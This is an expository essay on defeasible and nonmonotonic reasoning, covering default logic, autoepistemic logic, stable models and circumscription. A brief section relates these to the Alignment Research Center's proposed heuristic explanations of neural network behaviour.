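# Defeasible and nonmonotonic reasoning, and what it offers heuristic explanations of neural networks

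## Conclusions that new information can withdraw

In defeasible reasoning, the premises support a conclusion without guaranteeing it, so someone who learns more may have to withdraw the conclusion while keeping every premise. Logicians and computer scientists have built a family of formal systems, called nonmonotonic logic, to model it. Most ordinary thinking is defeasible. Someone who sees wet streets may conclude that it has been raining, then withdraw that conclusion after remembering that the street cleaners came this morning and seeing that the roofs are dry. The philosopher John Pollock gives a less obvious example in *Defeasible Reasoning*. Someone standing between two clock towers reads 2:45 on one, turns to read 2:45 on the other, and reports that the clocks agree. The report assumes that the first clock did not jump while the person was looking away. People could not reason far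 without making this assumption, even though nothing guarantees it.

### Monotonic consequence, and a penguin

Defeasible reasoning is easiest to understand by contrast with deductive reasoning. In logic, a model is a complete way things could be, in which each sentence of the language is either true or false. A set of sentences is consistent if at least one model makes all of them true. A conclusion follows deductively from some premises if it is true in every model in which all the premises are true. The deductive closure of a set of sentences is the set plus everything that follows deductively from it, including consequences nobody has worked out yet.

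Adding a premise can only strike models off the list. If a conclusion was true in all the models before, it is true in whichever ones remain, so nothing that followed ever stops following. Logicians call this property monotonicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* states it for any sets of premises Γ and Δ and any sentence p:

$$\text{If } \Gamma \vDash p, \text{ then } \Gamma \cup \Delta \vDash p.$$

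Here ⊨ means "has as a consequence" and Γ ∪ Δ is the two sets pooled together.

The stock counterexample is a bird by the name of Tweety. Birds usually fly, and Tweety is a bird, so Tweety flies. Then it turns out that Tweety is a penguin. With |~ for defeasible consequence, and the background knowledge that birds usually fly and penguins usually don't, the situation is this:

$$\{\text{bird}\} \mathrel{|\!\sim} \text{flies}, \qquad \{\text{bird}, \text{penguin}\} \mathrel{|\!\not\sim} \text{flies}.$$

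The premises have grown by one and a conclusion has gone. Tweety is still a bird, and birds still usually fly.

Classical logic handles rules with exceptions poorly, even when the exceptions are written into the rule. If "birds fly" means that all birds fly, a penguin that doesn't fly makes the premises inconsistent, and every sentence follows from inconsistent premises. Listing exceptions such as penguins, kiwis, and injured or newly hatched birds removes the contradiction, but the rule can then rarely be used. Applying it to Tweety requires establishing that Tweety falls under none of the exceptions, when all we know is that Tweety is a bird. The list also has no natural end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about laws of nature that admit exceptions, since there are exceptional cases that nobody has met yet and some that nobody may be able to imagine.

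Defeasible accounts avoid this by considering fewer models. In one common approach, a conclusion follows if it is true in the *most normal* models of the premises. In the most normal models of "Tweety is a bird", Tweety is an ordinary bird that flies. Adding the premise "Tweety is a penguin" rules out all of these models. In the most normal models that remain, which ranked much lower before, Tweety does not fly, so the added premise withdraws the earlier conclusion.

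Tweety's case involves new information, but a reasoner can also withdraw a conclusion without any. A detective with a complete case file might conclude from the first fifty pages that the suspect was at home, then withdraw that conclusion on finding a train ticket on page 200. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) uses Pollock's terms for the two kinds of retraction, calling it "synchronic" when new information brings it about and "diachronic" when it comes from analysing information already in hand. Most of the technical literature concerns the synchronic kind. Monotonicity compares two different sets of premises, so it has no bearing on a reasoner who is still working through a single set.

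### Defeasible, uncertain, mistaken

By Pollock's test, an argument is defeasible if someone can rationally give up its conclusion while still accepting all its premises. Rationally giving up the conclusion of a deductive argument requires giving up at least one premise. The test distinguishes defeasibility from doubt about the premises and from plain error, which people often confuse with it. For example, a naturalist who has seen many swans, all of them white, concludes that all swans are white, then travels to Australia and sees a black one. The naturalist must give up the generalisation, but all the earlier observations are still correct.

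A conclusion can also be uncertain because a premise is uncertain, even when the inference is deductively valid. For example, something seen in a tree at dusk is probably a bird, though it might be a bat. All birds have feathers, so it probably has feathers. Anyone who later denies that it has feathers must also deny that it is a bird.

Being defeasible is different from being mistaken, which just means being false. Many mistaken beliefs are validly deduced from a false premise, without any defeasible reasoning. A defeasible conclusion that turns out false may still have been reasonable, as "Tweety flies" was on the information then available. A withdrawn conclusion may also be true. Someone who hears that a keeper has clipped the wings of half the birds in Tweety's aviary should stop assuming that Tweety flies, though Tweety may still be able to fly.

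Even a conclusion with probability 1 can be defeasible, so we can't treat defeasible conclusions simply as ones with a probability somewhat below 1. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) gives an example. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability of roughly 1/ln N. If we know nothing about how the primality of x and x + 1 is related, we can treat the two events as independent, multiply their probabilities, and expect about N/ln² N pairs of neighbours (x, x + 1) up to N in which both numbers are prime. This figure grows without limit, and if we also treat the pairs as independent of one another, we conclude with probability 1 that there are infinitely many such pairs. But one of any two neighbours is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Once we notice this, we have to withdraw the conclusion, even though we have received no new fact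 about the numbers.

Christiano and colleagues call the uncertainty that such probabilities do measure "chance". For example, the same method predicts about one pair of primes two apart between 10,000 and 10,100, and finding none there would not be surprising. Defeasibility is the further possibility that the whole calculation leaves out a connection, which the probabilities do not account for.

High probability does not justify believing a claim outright if one's beliefs must be consistent and closed under deduction, meaning that they include everything that follows from them. Pollock discusses the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg introduced in 1961. A fair lottery has a million tickets, and each is nearly certain to lose, so one might believe of each that it will lose. One must then also believe that they all will lose. But the rules guarantee that one ticket wins, so these beliefs are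 inconsistent with the rules. Pollock concludes that one should not believe of any ticket that it will lose, only that it very probably will.

### When good reasons conflict

Many everyday generalisations conflict with one another, as the lottery beliefs do. The usual example is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are generally pacifists and Republicans generally are not. Someone who knows only this can consistently conclude either that Nixon was a pacifist or that he was not, and has no reason to prefer either conclusion.

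A sceptical reasoner accepts only what holds in every acceptable set of conclusions, and so has no view on whether Nixon is a pacifist. A credulous reasoner accepts whatever holds in at least one set. Such a reasoner can accept "Nixon is a pacifist" or "Nixon is not a pacifist", but never the two together, because they belong to different sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on nonmonotonic logic describes credulous conclusions as those a rational person may hold and sceptical conclusions as those a rational person must hold. Credulous reasoning suits someone who has to act and wants to see the options before choosing. Sceptical reasoning is the natural choice for deciding what to add to a store of beliefs.

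Sceptics can be more or less strict, as a small example shows (the entry gives it in symbols). One witness reports that the car was red and speeding, another that it was not red and was speeding, and a third that it was raining. The three reports are inconsistent together, and there are two largest consistent selections from them: the first report with the third, and the second with the third. Both selections entail that the car was speeding and that it was raining, so a sceptic who accepts whatever follows from every selection accepts both claims. A stricter sceptic uses only the reports that appear in every selection. Only the third report does, so this sceptic accepts only that it was raining. If a fourth witness denies that it was raining, the number of selections doubles to four, and two of them lack the third report, so both sceptics have to withdraw the claim that it was raining. As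 with Tweety, adding a premise has removed a conclusion, but this example uses no rule about what usually happens.

The conclusion "the car was speeding" rests on two reports that contradict each other, and whether to accept it is still disputed. The philosopher John Horty advised accepting such conclusions when having an answer is valuable and errors do little harm, and avoiding them as errors become more harmful.

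### Where the idea came from

Aristotle held that science deduces what we observe from definitions that hold without exception, while practical life relies on generalisations that hold only "for the most part". The *Topics* gives many examples of reasoning from such generalisations. Later logicians seem to have worked almost exclusively on deduction until well into the twentieth century.

The word "defeasible" entered philosophy from the law. In a paper given at a 1949 meeting of the Aristotelian Society and published in book form in 1951, the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that a claim can satisfy the standard definition of a contract and still fail because some further circumstance, such as duress, defeats it. Judges work only from the facts that the two parties choose to present, so their conclusions have to allow for missing facts. Loui (1995), in *Hart's Critics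 on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, calls the paper perhaps the first clear statement of defeasibility. Critics attacked its main thesis, about responsibility for actions, and Hart disavowed it, but readers continued to like the idea of defeasibility.

Roderick Chisholm took the term from Hart in 1957 and applied it to perception. He argued that if something appears red to me, I may presume that it is red, but the presumption lapses if I learn that all the light in the room is red. Stephen Toulmin also built on Hart. His *The Uses of Argument* (1958) distinguishes the warrant, which justifies the step from an argument's data to its claim, from the rebuttals, which are the circumstances in which that warrant fails.

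Artificial intelligence researchers came to defeasible reasoning independently. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes set out the situation calculus, a formal language in which a program could reason about actions and their results. They faced what they called the frame problem, which is how to work out what an action leaves unchanged, and they needed a presumption that things stay as they are unless something changes them. By the early 1980s McCarthy, Ray Reiter, Drew McDermott, Jon Doyle and others had developed several competing formal systems. According to Pollock, they knew nothing of the philosophical work. Pollock believed that he had devised the first formal semantics for defeasible reasoning in 1979, but he left it unpublished until 1986 because he knew no AI and supposed that nobody would be interested. He later described the AI accounts as "mathematically sophisticated but epistemologically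 naïve", though he warned readers that his own account was no doubt biased.

### A relation between sentences, or a property of arguments

Behind that jibe is a real disagreement about what the word "defeasible" applies to.

On the logical approach, nonmonotonicity is a property of a consequence relation between sets of sentences. The relation holds whether or not anybody believes the premises or has drawn the conclusion. Strictly, no conclusion is ever withdrawn, because it is a timeless fact that "bird" supports "flies" and that "bird and penguin" does not. One benefit is that the same relation covers hypothetical reasoning, such as planning for a situation that nobody thinks is actual.

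The epistemological approach starts with a reasoner. For Pollock, a reasoner builds arguments, some of whose steps are defeasible. Some of these arguments supply reasons against steps in others, and he calls such reasons defeaters. A reasoner can build an argument without believing its conclusion, so the theory has to settle which conclusions the reasoner ought to believe, given all the arguments built so far.

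The two approaches differ in whether they can describe what a reasoner is justified in believing so far. In the detective example, the case file contained the train ticket throughout, so what the file supports was the same on the first day as on the last. An account of the detective's arguments can also describe the first day, when the detective was justified in believing that the suspect was at home, though one more hour of reading would have removed that justification.

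David Israel turned this distinction into an objection in 1980. He granted that inference is nonmonotonic but argued that logic is not, and that talk of a nonmonotonic logic confuses rules for changing one's beliefs with facts about what follows from what. He also objected that typically no procedure can list all the nonmonotonic consequences of even a finite theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to this second objection that second-order logic has the same defect and still counts as logic. It answers the charge of confusion by arguing that defeasible consequence has uses beyond managing beliefs, in scientific explanation, in planning, and in filling out what a story leaves unsaid. I think this shows that the relation is worth studying, but a consequence relation alone does not settle what a reasoner with limited time should believe at a given moment.

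Wolfgang Spohn objected in 2002 that Pollock could check the rules of his argument-based theory only against intuitions about how a reasonable person would respond to particular cases. Deductive logic has an independent standard, truth in every model, but Spohn could find no counterpart in Pollock's system. According to the encyclopedia's entry, the objection applies equally to several rival theories, including default logic.

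### Heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on making AI systems behave as people intend, has proposed a new kind of defeasible argument. Training sets a neural network's weights, the numbers that govern its calculation, and researchers often want to know how the network behaves on average over some range of inputs. A proof from the weights would have to account for every way the network's parts might interact, including incidental ways, and ARC thinks this is unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the alternative, which is to presume that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out and compute a best guess on that basis, much as one guesses that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros by treating the digits as random. The result is a heuristic explanation.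 ARC calls it defeasible because the estimate has to change if somebody points out structure that it missed. Since the weights were all available from the start, further analysis of the network is typically what overturns the estimate, and logicians have studied this kind of retraction less. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues asked for a heuristic estimator, a program that would turn any set of such arguments into one best guess, but they knew of none that met their conditions. Logicians, philosophers and AI researchers have spent more than forty years working out when a defeasible conclusion holds and when it must be withdrawn, mostly for sentences that are true or false. How much of that work applies to a numerical estimate of what a network does?

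## Default logic

Default logic treats a generalisation such as "birds usually fly" as a rule of inference that people may use so long as nothing they know rules it out. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter devised it at the University of British Columbia. *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (Reiter, 1979) described the conclusions of such rules as beliefs that later observations may well overturn. The paper appeared the next year in a special issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, which logicians now regard as the point when nonmonotonic logic matured.

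### Rules, theories and extensions

A default rule has three parts:

$$\frac{\alpha : \beta}{\gamma}$$

A default rule, written α : β / γ in running text, has a prerequisite α, a justification β and a conclusion γ. Someone who believes α, and whose beliefs are consistent with β, may conclude γ. The name "justification" is slightly misleading, because β needs no evidence. For example, "birds usually fly" is written bird : flies / flies.

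A default rule does not have to assume the most likely case. In *A tutorial on default reasoning*, Antoniou (1998) writes the presumption of innocence as accused : innocent / innocent. A court can keep this rule even if most defendants turn out to be guilty, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

A default theory is a pair (W, D), where W is a set of facts and D is a set of default rules. Reiter required a rule's justification β to be consistent with the finished set of beliefs, which he called an extension. Checking β only against W, or against the beliefs reached so far, would miss contradictions with conclusions that other rules add later. The definition is circular, because the extension and the set of rules that apply depend on each other.

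Reiter dealt with the circle by defining an extension as a fixed point, meaning a set that a certain operation turns into itself. For any set of sentences S, let Γ(S) be the smallest set that

- contains all of W,
- contains everything that follows deductively from its own members, and
- contains γ for every rule α : β / γ in D such that α is in Γ(S) and ¬β is not in S.

A set E is an extension if Γ(E) = E. The same sets come out of a construction in stages, where Th stands for deductive closure:

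$$E_0 = W, \qquad E_{i+1} = \mathrm{Th}(E_i) \cup \left\{\gamma \;:\; \tfrac{\alpha\,:\,\beta}{\gamma} \in D,\ \alpha \in E_i,\ \neg\beta \notin E\right\}$$

E is an extension if it equals the union of all the stages. For a default to apply at a given stage, its prerequisite α must be in that stage and ¬β must be absent from the final E. The second condition requires knowing E in advance, so the stages can only test a candidate. One guesses E, computes the stages, and checks whether their union equals E.

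### Three small theories

An extension consists of the deductive consequences of W together with the conclusions of some of the rules. A theory with two rules therefore has at most four candidate extensions, and we can test them all.

Suppose it is a workday, and a strike notice hangs at the bus stop. W contains just "workday", and there are two rules:

- The bus rule is workday : ¬strike / bus. On a workday, conclude that the buses are running, unless something shows that there is a strike.
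- The strike rule is true : current / strike. Conclude that there is a strike, unless something shows that the notice is out of date. (A prerequisite of "true" means that the rule needs none.)

| Conclusions in the candidate | Rules that apply when tested against it | Conclusions the stages produce | Extension? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | both | bus, strike | no |
| bus | both | bus, strike | no |
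| strike | strike rule | strike | yes |
| bus, strike | strike rule | strike | no |

The only extension contains "workday" and "strike", but neither "bus" nor its negation. The example has the same structure as one that Antoniou gives with letters instead of words, and it shows why the final set matters. Someone who applies the bus rule before reading the notice gets "bus", and at that point the rule's assumption still holds. The strike rule then adds "strike", which makes that assumption false.

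Antoniou turns this into a procedure that people can carry out by hand, applying the rules one at a time and keeping two lists. The In list holds everything believed so far. The Out list holds the negation of every justification used, and none of these negations may become beliefs. An attempt fails if a sentence is on both lists. If no further rule applies and the attempt hasn't failed, the In list is an extension. Starting with the bus rule puts "strike" on the Out list, and the strike rule then puts it on the In list, so the attempt fails. Starting with the strike rule succeeds at once, because the bus rule can no longer apply.

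The Nixon diamond, a conflict over whether Richard Nixon was a pacifist, is named after the shape of its diagram and also uses two rules. W contains "Quaker" and "Republican", and the rules are Quaker : pacifist / pacifist and Republican : ¬pacifist / ¬pacifist. The candidate with neither conclusion fails because both rules apply to it. The candidate with both conclusions is inconsistent, so it contains every sentence, including the negation of each justification. Neither rule then applies, so the stages produce only the consequences of W and this candidate fails too. The candidate with only "pacifist" and the candidate with only "¬pacifist" each block the opposing rule and pass the test, so there are two extensions.

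Here a sceptic accepts only the candidate with neither conclusion, which was just shown not to be an extension. So a sceptic's beliefs need not form an extension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people usually read default logic credulously.

A single rule can produce this kind of conflict if the facts are incomplete. Etherington (1983), in *Formalizing Non-Monotonic Reasoning Systems*, considers two objects, A and B, at least one of which is a block, and a rule to assume that a thing is not a block. If we apply the rule to A, we conclude that B is a block, and if we apply it to B, we conclude that A is. No extension has both as blocks, since nothing supports that conclusion.

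The last theory has no facts and one rule, true : p / ¬p, which means "if p is consistent, conclude not-p". It has no extensions, because both candidates for an extension E fail. If E contains only logical truths, p is consistent with it, so the rule applies and adds ¬p, which E lacks. If E contains ¬p, the rule doesn't apply, and nothing else supports ¬p. Under the usual definitions, a sceptical reasoner accepts whatever is in every extension, so with no extensions it trivially accepts every sentence. A credulous reasoner accepts only what is in at least one extension, so it accepts nothing.

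Antoniou describes two attitudes to this. One is that the rule is nonsense and its author should fix it, much as nobody blames a programming language for a bug in a program. The other is that rules often come from many sources, each sensible by itself, and one bad combination shouldn't stop all reasoning. Witold Łukaszewicz took the second view in 1988. In his version, the reasoner records all the justifications used so far and skips any rule whose conclusion would contradict one of them. A rule such as true : p / ¬p then never applies, and every theory has an extension.

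### Normal defaults, and why they were not enough

In a normal default, the justification and the conclusion are the same sentence, as in bird : flies / flies. Reiter proved that a theory whose defaults are all normal always has an extension, and Etherington explains why. Applying a normal default adds its justification to the beliefs. A later default whose conclusion contradicts those beliefs cannot apply, because its conclusion is also its justification, which must be consistent with them. So no normal default can contradict the justification of one already applied, and applying them in any order leads to an extension.

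Adding normal defaults to a normal theory, unlike adding facts, also never destroys an extension, because each old extension is contained in some extension of the enlarged theory. A program that finds a few rules supporting a conclusion can therefore ignore the rest of D when establishing that some extension contains that conclusion. Reiter gave a complete proof method for normal defaults and showed how to connect it to a theorem prover that works backwards from the goal.

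But normal defaults cannot express when one rule should override another. Antoniou's example is Bill, who dropped out of high school. Dropouts are typically adults, and adults typically have jobs. Written as normal defaults, these rules yield one extension, in which Bill has a job. Each rule is reasonable, but the conclusion is doubtful because a typical dropout is not a typical adult. Etherington's version also includes the rule that dropouts typically don't have jobs. This produces two extensions, one in which the dropout has a job and one in which the dropout doesn't, although most people would choose the second.

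The remedy is to write the exception into the justification:

$$\frac{\text{adult} : \text{employed} \wedge \neg\text{dropout}}{\text{employed}}$$

This rule doesn't apply to Bill, but it still applies to an adult whose schooling is unknown. Moving "¬dropout" into the prerequisite would keep the rule normal, but then we would have to prove that someone isn't a dropout before using the rule, as in classical logic. A rule is semi-normal when its justification is the conclusion plus some extra condition, such as "¬dropout" here. Some logicians instead rank the rules, often preferring the more specific one, to avoid rewriting a rule for each new exception.

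Semi-normal rules bring back the possibility of having no extension. Etherington gives three of them, which amount to "A unless B", "B unless C" and "C unless A":

$$\frac{: A \wedge \neg B}{A}, \qquad \frac{: B \wedge \neg C}{B}, \qquad \frac{: C \wedge \neg A}{C}$$

Suppose we conclude A. We then cannot conclude C, which allows us to conclude B, but B contradicts the assumption behind A. Starting from B or C leads to the same problem. Etherington could not find a natural situation that fits this pattern. He proved that a semi-normal theory has an extension whenever its rules contain no circular dependency of this kind. Some theories with such a dependency also have extensions, and he knew of no way to tell from the form of the rules exactly which theories do.

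### Reasoning by cases, and reusing conclusions

Default logic also fails to draw some inferences that look safe. Suppose that Smith is either Amish or Quaker, and that both groups are normally pacifists. Smith is probably a pacifist, but this doesn't follow in default logic. The rules are Amish : pacifist / pacifist and Quaker : pacifist / pacifist. Each applies only if its prerequisite is among the beliefs, and we have only "Amish or Quaker". Neither rule applies, so the only extension contains neither "Smith is a pacifist" nor its negation. In general, r does not follow from "p or q" and the defaults p : r / r and q : r / r.

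We can get the conclusion by moving each prerequisite into an if-then statement, so that the Quaker rule becomes true : (Quaker → pacifist) / (Quaker → pacifist). Both if-then statements are then in the extension, and they imply that Smith is a pacifist. But if we learn that Jones is not a pacifist, the new rules also lead us to conclude that Jones is neither Amish nor Quaker, which the original rules did not imply.

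The logician David Makinson found a less obvious failure. Mathematicians can add a proved lemma to their axioms without changing what follows from them. Makinson's example shows that this is unsafe in default logic. It has no facts and two rules:

$$\frac{\text{true} : a}{a}, \qquad \frac{a \vee b : \neg a}{\neg a}$$

The rule for ¬a requires "a or b", which, with no facts, can only be derived from a. But ¬a is inconsistent with a, so the rule can't then be applied. The only extension therefore contains a and its consequences, including "a or b".

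Adding "a or b" to the facts creates a second extension, even though "a or b" was already a conclusion. The rule for ¬a can now apply without a being derived first, so the new extension contains ¬a and therefore b. A sceptic who believed a now has to withdraw it. This violates cautious monotonicity, the principle that adding a conclusion to the facts should not remove other conclusions.

The extra extension appears because "a or b" depended on assuming a, and turning it into a fact erased that dependence. In 1992 Torsten Schaub proposed storing a lemma as a default whose justification includes the lemma's assumptions. In this example the lemma would be true : a / (a ∨ b). It can't be used once someone has concluded ¬a, so the extra extension never appears. Gerhard Brewka instead built a new default logic in which adding lemmas is always safe, though Antoniou doubts that this is the right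 approach.

Default logic also checks each justification separately, so an extension can rely on assumptions that cannot all be true. In David Poole's example, a robot has two arms, and we know that one is broken but not which. By default, an arm is usable unless it is broken. Nothing shows that the left arm is broken, so we conclude that it is usable, and we conclude the same about the right arm. The only extension contains both conclusions along with the fact that one arm is broken. Schaub's constrained default logic prevents this by requiring all the justifications to be consistent together. This isn't always an improvement, as Antoniou shows with a traveller who packs a sweater if the weather may be bad and a swimsuit if it may be good. With no forecast, it is sensible to pack both, which Reiter's logic allows and Schaub's does not. Antoniou concludes that no version of default logic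 is the correct one, and that the choice depends on the problem.

### The cost of checking consistency

In first-order logic, which can express claims about all or some of the things in a domain, a program can list everything that follows from a set of premises. The program will eventually reach any sentence that follows, but it may run forever if the sentence doesn't follow. Logicians call such a problem semi-decidable. Applying a default requires knowing that ¬β does *not* follow, and no program can confirm this in every case. Whether a sentence follows from a first-order default theory is therefore not even semi-decidable.

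Propositional logic builds sentences from true-or-false atoms using only "and", "or" and "not", so a program can always check consistency by trying every combination of truth values, though the number of combinations doubles with each atom. This check is a standard NP problem, meaning that a guessed solution can be verified quickly. For default logic in this simpler setting, one can guess which rules apply, but verifying the guess takes consistency checks, each of which may itself be hard. Problems of this kind make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. In 1992 Georg Gottlob showed that deciding whether a theory has an extension, or whether some extension contains a given sentence, is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which means as hard as any problem of this kind. The sceptic's question, whether every extension contains the sentence, is Π₂ᵖ-complete, the counterpart for "every" instead of "some".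 On these results, an ideal default reasoner does more work than a deductive one, even though people rely on defaults partly to save effort.

The consistency check also makes default logic a poor fit for heuristic explanations. The presumption of independence resembles a normal default that treats two quantities as uncorrelated unless something shows that they are correlated. But Reiter's check covers everything that follows from the beliefs, including consequences that nobody has derived. In the neighbouring-primes example from Christiano and colleagues, arithmetic implies that one of x and x + 1 is even. If W contains arithmetic, the default never applies, so there is no mistaken estimate to withdraw. For a neural network, W would contain the weights and the input distribution, which together determine every correlation in the network. Any presumption of independence would therefore be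 either redundant or inconsistent with W. A model of someone who hasn't finished analysing a network would need a check that covers only what that person has derived so far.

### Autoepistemic logic and stable models

Robert Moore's autoepistemic logic (1985) concerns what reasoners can infer from their own lack of a belief. Moore's example is that if I had an older brother, I would know about it. I don't believe that I have one, so I conclude that I don't. With Bφ for "I believe φ", the premise is ¬B brother → ¬brother. Moore's counterpart to an extension is a stable expansion. For a set of premises A, this is a set T such that

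$$T = \mathrm{Th}\big(A \cup \{B\varphi : \varphi \in T\} \cup \{\neg B\varphi : \varphi \notin T\}\big).$$

T appears on both sides, so this too is a fixed point, and some premises have several expansions or none. The brother premise has one expansion, which contains ¬brother. That conclusion is defeasible for a different reason than "Tweety flies" is. The premise needs no exceptions, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, B refers to whatever set of beliefs it appears in, so its meaning can change as beliefs are added.

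Moore's definition allows some beliefs to support themselves. The premise Bφ → φ has an expansion that contains φ only because the reasoner believes φ. Reiter's stages rule this out because a rule can apply only after its prerequisite has been derived. In 1988 Kurt Konolige strengthened Moore's definition to exclude this circular support, and showed that the result matches default logic if we translate α : β / γ as (Bα ∧ ¬B¬β) → γ. Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński argue that Reiter's logic captures Moore's intuitions better than Moore's own logic does.

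Stable models apply the same idea to logic programs, which are lists of rules such as

flies ← bird, not penguin

In the rule flies ← bird, not penguin, the condition "not penguin" means that the program gives no way to derive "penguin". The rule is in effect the default bird : ¬penguin / flies. In 1988, Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz defined stable models by a test on a set of atoms M. The test deletes every rule that contains "not x" for some x in M, then deletes the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules. M is a stable model if the rules that are left yield exactly M. With "bird" as a fact, {bird, flies} is a stable model. The program p ← not p has no stable model, for the same reason that the default true : p / ¬p has no extension.

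These programs are easier to compute with than default theories. Since the rules use only atoms, checking an assumption such as "not penguin" only requires looking up whether "penguin" is in M. Once the variables are replaced with particular objects, finding a stable model is therefore an NP problem, one level below the problems Gottlob studied.

This is the basis of answer set programming, in which people write rules so that the stable models are the solutions to their problem. To colour a map, for example, someone writes rules that give every country one of three colours and forbid neighbours from sharing one. Each stable model is then a valid colouring. Solvers such as clingo, from the University of Potsdam, search for these models, and people use them for timetables, staff rosters and product configuration. Catala, a programming language for turning legislation into code, uses default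 logic itself, so a general provision holds unless an exception applies.

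## Circumscription and the assumption that things are normal

Circumscription handles exceptions without adding new rules of inference. A reasoner using it compares the models of the premises, keeps those in which as few things as possible are exceptional, and accepts whatever is true in all of those. John McCarthy developed it at Stanford in the late 1970s for programs that reason about actions, after he found two problems in that area that deduction could not handle.

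### What an action changes, and what it needs

In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to prove the seemingly trivial claim that if one person looks up another's number in a phone book and dials it, the two will end up in conversation. The proof failed because the premises didn't imply that the caller still had a telephone after looking up the number, or that the other person was still at home. McCarthy and Hayes could add premises to that effect, but each would cover only one fact and one action. The frame problem is that a full description of m facts and n actions might need m × n such premises, nearly all stating that an action leaves a fact unchanged.

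The call can also fail in ways the premises leave out. Someone may have torn out the page, the caller may be blind, or the phone system may be out of order. Nobody can list every condition an action needs to succeed, and McCarthy named this the qualification problem. McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) gives the example of crossing a river by rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and the right size for each other, and someone can always think of another requirement.

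McCarthy imagined posing an old puzzle to a listener. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The listener proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, which nothing in the puzzle excludes. When McCarthy rules out a bridge, the listener proposes a helicopter. When told the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak. McCarthy wanted a form of reasoning that would conclude that there is no bridge and no leak because the stated facts don't require either. Adding "there is a bridge" to the puzzle wouldn't contradict any of the stated facts, but the reasoning should then no longer conclude that there is no bridge.

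Some of McCarthy's critics thought probabilities were enough to rule out bridges and leaks, since both are unlikely. He replied that people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before they have thought of bridges or sea monsters, so they don't yet have a list of possibilities to assign probabilities to.

### The circumscription formula

Let A(P) be the axioms, written as one sentence, and let P be a predicate that we want to be true of as few things as possible. Circumscribing P in A gives

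$$A(P) \wedge \forall p\,\Big[\big(A(p) \wedge \forall x\,(p(x) \to P(x))\big) \to \forall x\,(P(x) \to p(x))\Big].$$

The lowercase p stands for any predicate that might replace P. A(p) means that the axioms would still hold after the replacement, and the next part means that p is true only of things that P is true of. If p meets both conditions, the formula requires P to be true only of things that p is true of, so the two are true of the same things. In other words, the axioms would fail if P were replaced by a predicate true of only some of the things P is true of. The formula is second-order because "for all p" ranges over predicates. McCarthy's 1980 version was a first-order template, and its user had to choose a particular p to put into it.

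Suppose the axioms state only that a, b and c are blocks. Taking p to be "is a, b or c" gives the conclusion that there are no other blocks. If we add that d is a block, this conclusion no longer follows. If the axioms state only that a or b is a block, we can conclude by circumscription that one of them is the only block, but not which one, much like Etherington's example of the two objects in default logic. Circumscribing "natural number" in the axioms "0 is a natural number" and "the successor of a natural number is a natural number" even gives the principle of mathematical induction.

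We can also describe circumscription with models. One model is smaller than another if both contain the same objects and agree on everything except P, and the objects P is true of in the smaller model are a proper subset of those it is true of in the larger. A model of the axioms is minimal if no other model of the axioms is smaller. The conclusions of circumscription are the sentences true in every minimal model, so it is a sceptical form of reasoning. It is also an early example of a preferential model, in which some states count as more normal than others.

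Circumscription can reach general conclusions that default rules miss. Given a default that blocks are not on top of one another, a reasoner can conclude that each named block isn't on block a. Circumscribing "on" also lets it conclude that nothing is on a. McCarthy also warned that the results depend on the predicates used to express the facts. Expressing the same facts about a stack of blocks with "above" rather than "on" can lead to different conjectures.

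### Birds, penguins and two kinds of abnormality

In 1982 Marvin Minsky used his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence to argue that logic, even nonmonotonic logic, was unsuited to common sense. His example was that birds can fly, except for ostriches, dead birds and any other exceptions that someone might think of. McCarthy answered in *A Bird Can Fly* (1982) with circumscription. The method he settled on, which McCarthy (1986), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, applied to many such examples, states each rule with an abnormality predicate and then minimises abnormality. Each predicate covers one aspect of a thing, because a penguin that is abnormal in how it moves may be quite normal in having feathers. For Tweety we need two:

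$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{bird}(x) \wedge \neg ab_1(x) \to \text{flies}(x)\\
&\text{penguin}(x) \wedge \neg ab_2(x) \to \neg\text{flies}(x)\\
&\text{penguin}(x) \to \text{bird}(x)
\end{aligned}$$

So ab₁ covers birds that are abnormal with respect to flying, and ab₂ covers penguins that are abnormal with respect to not flying.

Suppose first that we have only the bird rule and the fact that Tweety is a bird. The formula above then fails to give "Tweety flies". Take a model in which Tweety doesn't fly and so is abnormal. The only way to remove the abnormality is to make Tweety fly, but the definition compares models only if they agree on everything except ab₁, including which things fly. The model therefore counts as minimal. To get the intended conclusion, we have to let "flies" vary during the comparison. Writing Z for the predicates that may vary, the formula becomes

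$$A(P,Z) \wedge \forall p\,\forall z\,\Big[\big(A(p,z) \wedge \forall x\,(p(x) \to P(x))\big) \to \forall x\,(P(x) \to p(x))\Big],$$

so that a rival p may come with its own account z of what flies. A model in which Tweety flies and nothing is abnormal is now smaller than one in which Tweety is an abnormal bird, and the conclusion follows.

Once we add the other two axioms, we also have to let "penguin" vary. Every penguin is abnormal, because it breaks either the bird rule by not flying or the penguin rule by flying. If the comparison held "penguin" fixed, a model in which Tweety is a penguin would be minimal, and we could not conclude that Tweety flies. Letting it vary solves this, but we then also conclude that there are no penguins beyond those the facts require. Whoever writes the axioms has to judge whether that is acceptable.

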